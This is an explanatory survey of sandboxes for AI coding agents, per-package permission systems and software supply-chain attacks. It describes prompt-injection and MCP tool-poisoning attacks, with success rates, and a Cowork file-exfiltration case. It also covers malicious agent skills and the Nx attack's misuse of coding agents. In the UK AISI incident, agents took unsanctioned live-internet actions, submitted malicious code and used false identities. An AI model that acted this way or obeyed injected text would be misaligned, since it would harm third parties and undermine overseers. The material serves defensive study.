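Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and network connections. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much contact they allow between a program and the kernel of the host, the computer it runs on. The start-up times below come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Wang and Zheng measured the times for Docker and their own sandbox, also called Sandlock, and gave approximate figures for the others.

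| Kind | What it restricts | Start-up time | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules, such as Landlock and seccomp on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS | Files, network access and particular system functions | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Each operating system needs its own version |
| Container, such as Docker | The program gets its own file tree and network | 300 ms | Someone has to build and maintain an image of the software |
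| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A substitute kernel handles the program's requests | 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or not at all |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The program gets a separate kernel and only the files and connections that the host provides | 100 ms | It needs hardware support and more memory |
| WebAssembly | The program can call only the functions that its host provides | No figure | Someone has to compile each program for it, which rules out many ordinary tools |

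Start-up time matters because a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If each command ran in a new sandbox, starting the sandboxes for 40 commands would take 12 seconds in total with Docker but about a quarter of a second with Sandlock.

Programs in containers or under operating-system rules still use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can affect all of them. Wang and Zheng therefore recommend small virtual machines over their own sandbox when potentially hostile customers share a computer. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, also considers virtual machines stronger than containers, but finds them harder to compare with rules such as Seatbelt's, because which is stronger depends on the attacks one expects. Only one of the 22 sandboxes Prasakis compares uses WebAssembly.

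Anthropic uses three of these kinds of sandbox. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which works on a developer's computer, uses operating-system rules. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users are less likely than developers to know whether a shell command is safe to approve.

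At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. It moved local MCP servers out too, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Companies also found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine.

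Agent sandboxes normally surround a whole process and do not separate the third-party packages inside it.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains the design. Claude Code previously asked the user before making changes or running most commands. With the sandbox on, it can run commands without asking as long as they stay within set limits. Suppose a developer starts it in a folder called "refund-page" and asks it to fix a bug:

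1. **Files.** Commands can read and change files in "refund-page" but cannot change files anywhere else. By default they can still read files outside the folder, although the developer can block particular paths.
2. **Network.** Commands have no direct internet connection. Their traffic goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards it only to approved domains.
3. **Requests for more access.** If a command tries to reach a new domain, the proxy asks the developer whether to allow it. Claude Code also notifies the developer when a command tries to go beyond the other limits.

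Anthropic stresses that the file and network limits depend on each other. For example, commands can read files outside the folder, so only the network limit keeps them from sending a private key to a stranger.

The web version of Claude Code, which runs on remote servers, also keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox. The agent needs permission to save its work to the shop's repository on GitHub, a site that hosts code, but the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a second proxy. When the agent sends a change, this proxy checks the credential and checks that the change is going to the approved branch, a separate line of work within the repository. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

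*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the same idea to other secrets. The agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder for each secret, and a proxy on the host inserts the real value when a request goes to the right service. If the service repeats the secret in its reply, the proxy removes it. The agent therefore cannot reveal the secret, but it can still misuse the access the secret provides, for example by sending bad code to the approved branch.

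### Fewer prompts

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar aim and chose a sandbox over increasingly detailed lists of permitted commands, according to its *Agent Sandboxing*. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures come from the products' makers and measure interruptions, not attacks prevented.

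Permission prompts may be more useful when there are fewer of them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since most requests may have been harmless.

Products handle the remaining requests in different ways. Zed, another code editor, shows the user which permissions the agent requests and the reason it gives. The agent cannot request write access to the folder that holds a project's version history. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses a second model to review its coding agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. The second model can approve low-risk requests and riskier ones that the user has clearly authorized.

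Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and lets through about 17 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore treats it as an addition to the sandbox, not a replacement for it.

Agents also have to recognise when a sandbox has caused a failure. Cursor's agents at first kept repeating a blocked command without requesting more access. Betts and colleagues changed the error messages so that they identified the responsible restriction and, in some cases, suggested requesting permission. The agents then recovered much more often.

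### Files and addresses, not purposes

A sandbox can allow the coding agent to change the file that processes refunds, but it cannot distinguish a bug fix from a change that removes the refund limit, because both are writes to the same permitted file. Someone has to review or test the code to tell them apart.

The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. Installing packages requires the internet, but running the tests afterwards may not. With Sandlock, the harness can withdraw network access when the tests begin. It can also divide a task into stages, so that one stage reads private files without network access and another uses the network without access to those files. But some steps need both the files and the network, and Sandlock does not check what one stage passes to the next.

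Sandlock's network rules can limit the type of web request and the path on a site as well as the address, for example to let an agent download files but not upload them. Most web traffic is encrypted, so Sandlock has to decrypt it to check the request type and path. This requires programs in the sandbox to trust an extra security certificate. Without one, Sandlock can check only the destination.

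### Access that the work requires

Blocking all outside access would make most coding agents much less useful. Ghosh points out that an agent needs the network to install packages, credentials to use its model and repository, and a way to hand back its work. An agent can also do harm through each of these.

OpenAI's own deployment allows connections to expected domains, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted domain waits up to two minutes for someone to approve it. The agent returns its work as a list of proposed changes, and software outside the virtual machine accepts or rejects the changes to each file. These arrangements let the agent do more, but someone still has to maintain the lists and answer the requests.

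Even a short list of allowed domains can permit more than its author intended, because many people may have accounts on the same domain. Cowork, for example, has to connect to Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account there. The network check allowed the upload because the domain was on the list.

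Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as granting access to every function available there. It narrowed this access for its own service by adding a proxy that accepts only requests with the current session's token. Claude Code's proxy for GitHub similarly checks the branch as well as the site. Such checks require software that can interpret a particular service's requests, so they take more work than adding a domain to a list. They can also introduce new flaws. In Anthropic's experience, the failures occurred in software it had built around established components such as gVisor, rather than in those components.

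### Builds that break

Existing developer tools are generally built to run with all of the user's permissions. Betts and colleagues note that many commands need unexpected access even for a basic build or test. Wang and Zheng ran four common tools in Sandlock without modifying them, but had to grant access to the tools' temporary folders. They have not yet studied compatibility with a wider range of software.

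Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why Windows's own isolation features did not suit OpenAI's coding agent. AppContainer is designed for applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost any developer tool. Windows also offers a disposable virtual machine, but this is missing from the Home edition, and the agent needs access to the user's real files and tools.

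OpenAI's first prototype relied partly on programs to respect its network settings, which was unreliable. Windows' firewall could enforce network limits, but it could not apply them only to the agent's commands while those ran under the user's own account. OpenAI therefore created separate accounts for the agent's commands and a firewall rule that blocks one of those accounts from the internet. An administrator has to approve this setup.

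Combining sandboxes does not always give full protection. According to NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench*, neither Claude Code's nor Cursor's sandbox provides full coverage inside a container. Claude Code's runs in a reduced mode, and Cursor's needs host features that the container may not provide.

When a sandbox interferes with work, turning it off can be the easiest fix. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported problems with shells, search tools and network address lookups in its sandbox. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

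There is little evidence about how often people turn sandboxes off. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of the 80 respondents used coding agents:

| Use of a sandbox | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current user | 26 | 38.2% |
| Former user | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Among the 33 current and former users, eight mentioned trouble with networking, eight had to set up their tools from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. But of those who had never used a sandbox, 60 percent had not considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Difficulty of use was therefore only part of the reason people did not use sandboxes. Prasakis recruited mainly through personal contacts, a startup group and a university course, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower outside this sample.

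Companies can prevent employees from turning the sandbox off. OpenAI, for example, requires its staff to run Codex in one of two sandboxed modes, and they cannot override this setting. Staff can still ask to run individual commands outside the sandbox, and some common, harmless commands run outside it without approval.

### The UK tests

An agent can also cause harm through access that its sandbox deliberately provides. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents in virtual machines had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

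In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

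No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

The results do not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The filters were off and the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the exercise. However, agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

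AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access, and it is adding more detailed network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A list of approved domains would not be enough, because an agent allowed to download a tool from GitHub could also submit code to a stranger's project there.

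## Third-party packages that share a program's permissions

A sandbox's limits apply to a whole process, so all the code in the process has the same access. Suppose the programmers of the shop's support assistant import a package to format dates in its emails as "3 March" instead of "2026-03-03". The assistant's process holds the payment key in an environment variable (a setting the process receives when it starts) and is allowed to connect to the payment service. In most programming languages, the date package and any packages it imports in turn can also read that key and open that connection. These permissions are ambient, like the compiler's home files license at Tymshare.

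### How many strangers a program trusts

Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for npm, the JavaScript package registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions.

Programmers choose only a few of these packages themselves. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies in 2018, up from 1.3 in 2011, but those dependencies had dependencies of their own, which brought the total to about 80. JavaScript does not separate the privileges of packages, so each one could read files and use the network when run on Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser.

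Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated that 20 maintainer accounts could together affect more than half of all npm packages. The most popular packages were somewhat safer than average because each relied on about 20 maintainers, compared with an average of 40.

These counts are now old, and later work measures other languages in other ways. *ZTDJAVA* (Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) lists between 3 and 111 dependencies for each of eight Java programs. *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* (McClintock and Dethridge) reports that 9 percent of Go packages have an indirect dependency that uses the standard library's functions for running other programs. A developer who reads only the package's own code would not see that use.

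### Event-stream and Shai-Hulud

In September 2018 a new maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package for handling streams of data, added a dependency called flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that one version of flatmap-stream contained hidden code aimed at Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built a release, the code changed a file in another package, and the build included that file in the app. On users' devices, the changed app looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to an outside server. Copay shipped the code in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

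A package that transforms streams doesn't need to write to other packages' files, read wallet keys or contact a server. It could do all three because it shared the permissions of the build process and the app. Event-stream was not an especially attractive target, since about 5,500 packages depended on it directly or indirectly and 1,165 other packages had at least as many dependents.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, used the permissions that npm packages have during installation. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how the attackers took over maintainers' accounts and added the worm to post-install scripts, which npm runs automatically on the computer of anyone who installs the package. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the worm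 searched for credentials for GitHub and the main cloud services and sent them to the attackers. It also logged in to npm as the developer who had installed the package and published infected versions of that developer's other packages, spreading to more than 500 packages in total.

The scripts ran with all the permissions of the person installing the package, so they could read saved credentials that the package never used. GitHub announced that it would require stronger logins for publishing and limit some publishing tokens to seven days. These changes make a stolen token less useful to a worm, but an installed package can still read whatever its user can.

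### Java's Security Manager

Java tried for 25 years to give different pieces of code different permissions. Its Security Manager, part of the first release, kept applets (small programs loaded from web pages) from accessing the user's files and network. Java 1.2 extended it to let administrators grant particular permissions to any code, including a library on the same computer.

When code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the running code that had led to the attempt. If the date package called a file-reading package to get the shop's settings file, both needed permission to read it. This prevented a confused deputy, because a package without access could not gain it by calling a package that had it.

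However, the rule also requires an application to have the permissions needed by the libraries it calls, such as permission to read a file that the application's own code never reads. Library authors could prevent this with extra code, but *JEP 411* (2021), from OpenJDK, the Oracle-led project that develops Java, concluded that the rules for doing so were too complex to interest most developers. The easiest solution was to grant a library every permission.

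OpenJDK gave two further reasons for retiring the Security Manager. Developers could not use it to restrict only one kind of access. To limit which files a program could read, they had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. The Security Manager was also slow, so Java left it off by default, which gave library authors little reason to support it.

The system also required a lot of work from Java's own developers. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) counts over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own permissions. For example, when a program without permission to read files requested the local time, the time library had to use its own, stronger permission to open Java's time-zone file.

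A few products, such as Elasticsearch and Tomcat, came with policies for Java's Security Manager. But few applications turned it on, and Mullan and Buckley found that most of those granted their code every permission. Java 24 disables the Security Manager completely. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers and operating-system sandboxes instead, which are widely used and easier to learn.

The campaign website *Discuss JEP 411* objected that Java was removing its tool for least privilege without replacing it. The objection is fair for packages, because a container does not separate a program's date package from its payment code.

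Microsoft's .NET Framework had a comparable system, Code Access Security, which granted code permissions based on evidence such as its origin and who had signed it. Newer versions of .NET do not support it, and OpenJDK cited this as a sign that the industry was abandoning such permissions.

### A compartment for each JavaScript package

Hardened JavaScript applies the object-capability model to JavaScript. It runs code in compartments that start with no ambient authority, not even network access, according to the npm description of its software. Its website lists Agoric, which uses it to confine smart contracts, and Moddable, which uses it to confine programs on embedded devices.

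LavaMoat uses these compartments to restrict the packages in an ordinary JavaScript program. A policy file lists the platform functions and other packages that each dependency may use, and LavaMoat loads each package into a compartment that contains only those. The policy covers direct and indirect dependencies, but not the application's own code. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses LavaMoat when building and running its browser extension.

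LavaMoat also freezes JavaScript's built-in types, such as Array, before any package runs. All packages in a program share these types, so without freezing, a package could change one and affect every other package, including one that checks refunds.

LavaMoat's *Using Policies* explains that the tool generates the policy automatically by scanning the program's code and recording what each package uses. JavaScript is too flexible for the scan to find everything, so a developer may have to add missing permissions in a second file. Some packages do not work under LavaMoat until someone patches them.

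### The date package asks for the network

Suppose the support assistant runs under LavaMoat and the scan finds that the date package uses one platform function, which prints warnings. A simplified entry in the policy would be:

```
"date-format": {
  "globals": { "console.warn": true }
}
```

The package can print a warning about an invalid date, but it cannot open files, make web requests or read the environment variable that contains the payment key.

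The next version of the package downloads the latest time-zone rules from its maintainer's website, using JavaScript's standard "fetch" function. If the programmers install it and keep the old policy, "fetch" is missing from the package's compartment and the download fails. The assistant might then use old time-zone rules or crash, depending on how well the package handles the error.

The programmers are more likely to run the scan again, as LavaMoat recommends after an update. The new entry is:

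```
"date-format": {
  "globals": { "console.warn": true, "fetch": true }
}
```

LavaMoat would now allow the request, so the protection depends on somebody noticing the change. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* says that the generated policy provides security only if someone reviews it. It advises taking a closer look when, for example, a package for basic string operations suddenly uses the network and environment variables.

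The reviewer could refuse by setting "fetch" to false in the override file. The policy lists functions but not addresses, so accepting would let the package send a request to any site, which is more access than it needs. A better solution is for the assistant's own code to download the rules and pass them to the package, much as Hardy's customer opened the output file and passed it to the compiler. McClintock and Dethridge similarly recommend packages that need few privileges and accept objects that carry the access. But the maintainer would have to change the package.

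Even if the reviewer accepts, the policy limits the damage. The package could send the dates it receives to a stranger, but it could not send the payment key unless a later version also got access to environment variables, which would require another new line in the policy.

### Zero-trust dependencies for Java

Amusuo and colleagues returned to per-package permissions for Java with a simpler design. Their prototype, ZTDJAVA, checks only four operations: reading files, writing files, opening network connections and running shell commands. It modifies Java's own classes for these operations when a program starts, so nobody has to rewrite the packages.

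Like the Security Manager, it checks that every package in the chain of calls leading to an operation has permission. It reduces the spread of permissions by distinguishing direct from indirect access, so a package can be allowed to run a particular command through another package but not directly.

ZTDJAVA learns the policy by running the program and recording which files, addresses and commands each package uses. This is practical only if few packages need access, so Amusuo and colleagues analysed 4,387 popular Java libraries, and then examined 103 dependencies of nine working programs:

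| Operation | Libraries with code for it | Dependencies with code for it, of 103 | Dependencies that did it when the programs ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 33% | 46 | 4 |
| Write a file | 28% | 46 | 1 |
| Open a network connection | 12% | 6 | 0 |
| Run a shell command | 9% | 15 | 0 |

Most packages could therefore lose most of their permissions without disrupting the programs that use them. But the nine programs came from a benchmark suite, and an agent that constantly calls outside services would presumably have more packages that need network access.

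In a larger set of 16 programs, about five packages per program typically needed a policy, though one program had 19. The prototype caused almost no slowdown on average. The Security Manager slowed the 12 programs that could run under it by an average of 21 percent, mostly because the programming tool Eclipse took three times as long. Eight of the 12 slowed by less than 1 percent or not at all, so speed alone does not explain why so few people used the Security Manager.

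ZTDJAVA is a research prototype, and its policies block any legitimate behaviour that did not occur during the recorded runs. All 16 programs worked under their policies, but the test used the same benchmark tasks that had produced those policies, so it could not measure how often a policy would block a new task. For programs that cannot risk an interruption, ZTDJAVA can send an alert instead of blocking the access.

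### Limits on whole processes, and reports without limits

Other tools restrict what a program can do but do not set separate permissions for each package. Deno, a JavaScript runtime, gives a program access to files and the network only if the user grants it. According to Deno's documentation, all code on the same thread has the same privileges, so the user cannot grant network access to a payment package and withhold it from a date package on that thread.

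Node.js has an optional permission system that also covers the whole process. Its version 26 documentation, *Permissions*, compares the system to a seat belt that prevents trusted code from causing accidental damage, and warns that malicious code can bypass the system. The version 20 documentation also described permissions for modules, which could control what third-party dependencies were allowed to load, but the version 26 page no longer includes them.

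With the process-wide system, an agent's programmers can still have the harness read its settings file at the start and then permanently give up access to it, so no package can open the file later. This does not remove a key already in the program's memory.

WebAssembly can limit the functions available to each package, as well as to a whole program. Each package becomes a component with its own memory. A date-formatting component would receive a date and return text, but could not read the rest of the assistant's memory. Someone has to compile each package and define its interface, and components have to copy most of the data they exchange. Some cloud platforms and plug-in systems use components, but most packages on registries such as npm are not available as components.

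Google's Capslock analyses Go packages and reports which privileged operations they can reach, including through their dependencies. Google calls these operations "capabilities", but they are not tokens that grant access. The tool does not restrict the packages, so someone still has to decide how to act on the report. When Google (2023) introduced Capslock, it planned a later version that would let maintainers declare the operations their packages need and confine the packages to those. In the meantime, a developer can use the report to compare two packages or to notice that an update has gained network access.

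### Shared objects, native code and install scripts

Packages in one program have to exchange objects, and an object can give its recipient more access than it should have. In a browser, a package that receives the object representing the page can use it to reach functions its policy doesn't allow. Node.js stores many small pieces of binary data in one shared block of memory, and each piece includes a reference to the whole block, so a package that receives one piece can reach the others. LavaMoat therefore recommends extra review of security-critical code that passes such data around.

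Packages also share the processor, and Hardened JavaScript does not stop code in one compartment from running an endless loop, which would halt the whole program. In Java, a package can hand work to a thread that another package started. The chain of calls then no longer includes the package that made the request, so ZTDJAVA cannot check that package's permissions.

Most of these checks do not cover native code, which runs directly on the processor instead of inside the language's runtime. ZTDJAVA can restrict the loading of native libraries, but not what they do once loaded. LavaMoat's policy has a separate setting for packages that load native code, and its documentation recommends reviewing every use of it carefully. This limit matters for AI software because many packages for numerical computing and machine learning contain native code. Neither LavaMoat nor ZTDJAVA works with Python,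 the language in which many agents are written, including those built with the main versions of LangChain and LlamaIndex.

Install scripts run before the program starts, so a policy that takes effect at run time cannot restrict them. LavaMoat has a separate tool that turns off all install scripts except those of packages on a list the developer keeps. The tool would have stopped Shai-Hulud's scripts on the computers of developers who used it, unless an infected package was already on their list.

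A LavaMoat policy also protects only one application, not every application that uses the same package. In September 2025 attackers published a malicious version of "debug", a package used by MetaMask's software kit for other developers. GitLab's *GHSA-qj3p-xc97-xw74* (2025), a security advisory, warns developers who installed or updated the kit during a two-and-a-half-hour period and then deployed their applications. MetaMask protects its own extension with LavaMoat, but each of those developers would have needed a policy for their own application.

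### Policies that age

Any update can change which permissions a package needs. McClintock and Dethridge found that under 2 percent of updates to Go packages require a new privileged operation. If npm packages behaved similarly, a program with 80 dependencies that each released one update a month would produce fewer than two such changes a month. A small team could review that many, and each change would be more noticeable because it was rare.

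In practice, developers face these reviews alongside many other warnings. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports that npm developers in a survey complained that security tools produce "too much noise", which makes real threats hard to find. Reviewing new permissions also misses a malicious update to a package that already has the access the attack needs. For example, a package that sends web requests could start sending them to a different address without any change in its LavaMoat policy.

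Indirect dependencies make the review harder. LavaMoat identifies each package by its route through the dependency tree, so another package with the same name cannot inherit its permissions. But an ordinary update can change the route, and the reviewer must then work out whether a familiar package has moved in the tree or a different package has the same name.

A package's maintainers know best what permissions it needs, but they have little reason to write them down because the benefit would go to the programs that use the package. Many widely used packages have no active maintainer. LavaMoat, ZTDJAVA and Capslock therefore work out permissions from a package's code or behaviour, but this doesn't establish whether the package should have those permissions.

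### Evidence that partial separation helps

Defenders of per-package permissions reply that imperfect enforcement still blocks many attacks. Amusuo and colleagues tested this with known flaws in Java libraries. Of the 118 serious flaws they first examined, 55 gave an attacker access to files, the network or the shell. Denying the library a whole type of access that it never used would have been enough to stop 32 of these. The other 23 needed a narrower rule, such as a list of permitted files.

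They then recreated 15 of the flaws in small test programs, including the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a logging library that millions of Java programs used. ZTDJAVA blocked all 15 attacks. The researchers also added nine of the vulnerable libraries to real programs, using policies learned from each program's normal operation. ZTDJAVA blocked every attack in those programs too.

This is good evidence about accidental flaws, where the attacker controls only the data that a library processes. It is weaker evidence about malicious packages, which an attacker can write to avoid the checks, and none of the tests included such a package. More than half of the 118 flaws were also of kinds the system could not address, such as those that let an attacker crash a program or misuse its own functions. OpenJDK had similarly complained that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous types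 of software weakness on a 2020 industry list.

The event-stream attack suggests that a policy could also stop some malicious packages. The attackers encrypted most of their code, so a scan like LavaMoat's would probably have missed that it needed file access. The policy would then not have granted that access, and the code's attempt to change another package's file would have failed if Copay had run its build under the policy.

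Programmers can get part of the same benefit for an agent by moving the payment key and the refund check from the harness into a separate process with few dependencies, as with the sandboxed coding agent. A hostile date package in the harness could still request a refund, but it could not read the key or change the check.

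## Tool servers, skills and other add-ons from outside suppliers

An agent uses outside components besides packages. The shop's programmers might build the support assistant on a framework such as LangChain, connect it to another company's MCP server for payments, add a "skill" for handling complaints, and run a model whose weights they downloaded.

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and often scripts. According to *SkillScope* (2026), the agent first sees only the skill's name and description. If these match the user's request, it loads the full instructions into its prompt and may then run the scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a skill lets its author direct how the agent uses the permissions it already has, without giving it new ones.

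Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading billions of weights, and some weight file formats can also contain code that runs when a program loads the file.

### Tool descriptions as dependencies

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends the names and descriptions of its tools. Descriptions from every connected server go into the same prompt, so one supplier's text can affect how the model uses another supplier's tools. For example, a calendar tool's description might contain a false rule about where to send email, and the model might follow it when using the shop's own email tool.

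This attack, called tool poisoning, works even if the agent never calls the calendar tool, so restricting that tool's permissions would not help. The tool's description is a dependency, like a package, because an outsider writes it and it can change what the agent does.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models act on poisoned tool descriptions, using 1,348 test cases built from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. In each case, the prompt contained a server's real tools and one extra tool with a poisoned description, and the user made an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful if the model issued a call to a real tool that would carry out the attacker's action, so the results measure attempts rather than completed harm.

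Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5 percent. It varied with the type of attack:

| What the poisoned description causes | Average success |
|---|---|
| The model changes an argument in a call the user wanted | 46.7% |
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool offers, and the model calls a different tool | 36.7% |
| The user asks for something else, and the model makes an extra call | 26.7% |

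The highest attack success rate was 72.8 percent, for o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1 percent, for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on raised the rate for the smaller Qwen3-8B from 14.0 to 41.8 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The pattern is inconsistent, though, since Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-8B in both modes. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text.

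*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) reported tests of 18 models in 12 agent frameworks that actually executed the tool calls. None of the frameworks had a defence designed against tool poisoning. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the poisoned text as a prompt injection but sent the data anyway, so tool calls still need to be checked even when a model can recognise an attack.

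A supplier can also change a description after a customer has approved it. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), MCP has no way to pin the version of a tool description. The harness could store a hash of each description and ask for approval again if the description changes, but this would not detect a change in the server's behaviour if the description stayed the same.

### One refund through an outside server

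Suppose an outside supplier hosts the payment server, and Ines asks the assistant to refund 30 dollars on order 1042:

1. The model requests the refund, and the harness checks that the order matches the open ticket.
2. The shop's gateway checks the amount against its rules and forwards the call.
3. The supplier's MCP server receives the call and writes its own request to the payment service, using its own key.
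4. The payment service checks that the key permits refunds and pays out the money.
5. The MCP server reports the result to the assistant.

The shop enforces its policy in steps 1 and 2, where it controls the software. From step 3 onwards, it has only the supplier's promise to follow the policy. The server could request a refund of 300 dollars, or refund a different order, and still report that it had refunded 30 dollars on order 1042. The payment service would enforce the limits on the server's key, but those limits don't depend on Ines or her ticket.

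If the shop ran the server on its own computers, it could inspect the code and put the process in a sandbox. But the server would still write the request to the payment service. The shop's policy would extend to step 4 only if the payment service required a credential for this particular refund and checked the order and amount itself. A malicious server could then block the refund but not redirect or increase it.

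### Servers with broad keys of their own

Many servers hold credentials that permit far more than their tools need. *MAP* (2026) gives the example of a server that should only read data for reports but logs in to the database with an account that can also change it. The model's arguments can affect the commands that the server sends to the database, so an injected instruction could lead the server to send one that deletes records. The database would accept the command because the account has permission, which makes the server a confused deputy. A separate read-only account would prevent the deletion, whatever arguments the model supplied.

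*MAP* identified 272 code repositories for MCP servers that use SQL databases. In 46 of them, it found credentials written directly into the files, including 252 passwords. Anyone who can read such a file may be able to bypass the gateway.

Servers that handle files have a similar problem. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) confirmed 150 cases in which MCP servers could reach files that their purpose did not seem to require. In 136 of them, the server returned a secret that the researchers had planted. The researchers had to infer the proper limits from each server's purpose, so some developers might dispute those limits.

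Servers also accumulate permissions. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that they request more as they gain features but keep those permissions after the features are removed.

### The fake Postmark server

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm, posing as an MCP server from the email service Postmark. Postmark reported that the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding code that secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside server. OSV's malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the attacker uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. A large number of past versions is therefore weak evidence that a package is trustworthy.

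The package had permission to send the user's email and could read every message it sent. A gateway checking the agent's tool call would have missed the blind copy, because the package added it afterwards. A list of approved sites would probably not have helped either, since the blind copy went through the same email service as the original. Staying on an earlier version would have kept the malicious code out. The email service could also have blocked the copy by restricting which addresses could receive messages. That restriction would suit an agent that sends reports to colleagues better than one that writes to new customers every day.

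### Nx and the coding agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software with about six million installs a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, the attackers had stolen Nx's npm publishing token through a flaw in its automated workflows. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours. When a developer installed one, a script collected secrets from the computer and posted them publicly on GitHub from the developer's account. The script also tried to use any AI coding agents on the computer to find more files.

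The script had all the developer's permissions, and through the coding agents it could use theirs too. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed and that about half of the victims had at least one such agent installed. The agents helped the attackers less than one might expect:

- They succeeded in taking data in under a quarter of cases.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
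- Gemini's default limits, which confine it to its working folder, blocked almost a quarter of its attempts.
- Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files that the agents had helped to leak, whereas the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000.

Limits on the agents' file access therefore helped, but turning off install scripts would have stopped the attack before it reached the agents. Nx has since replaced its publishing token with a system that verifies the project's build pipeline, and a person must now approve each release.

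### Malicious skills

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) cites an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, a count that later rose to 824 as the registry grew. Snyk (2026) had people check suspicious skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Eight of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published its findings.

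ClawHub then introduced automated screening, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, identified five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Some installed data-stealing software. One made agents recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. That skill downloaded its list of links each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations without releasing a new version. Another directed agents to send their users' cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet. OpenClaw removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

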